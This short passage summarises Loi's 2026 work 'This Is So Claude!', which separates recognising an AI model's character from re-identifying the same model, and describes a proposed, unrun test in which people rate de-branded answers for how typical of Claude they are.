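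In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) distinguishes recognising a character from meeting the same individual again. Guitar fans can recognise an unfamiliar solo as typical of David Gilmour, though a skilled imitator could play in the same style. Similarly, several models could share one character, and one model could change character while remaining the same model. This fits people's attachment to GPT-4o, which lasted through several updates. Loi suggests that people may be attached to a continuing character even when nobody can settle whether the thing behind it is the same.

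Researchers could test whether such characters exist independently of their names. Loi proposes removing the branding and well-known phrases from unfamiliar answers, then asking people to rate how typical of Claude each answer is. If the ratings agreed across many kinds of task, the raters would probably be recognising more than a few verbal habits. Loi has not run the test, and researchers would have to specify which version of Claude, or which group of versions, wrote the answers.
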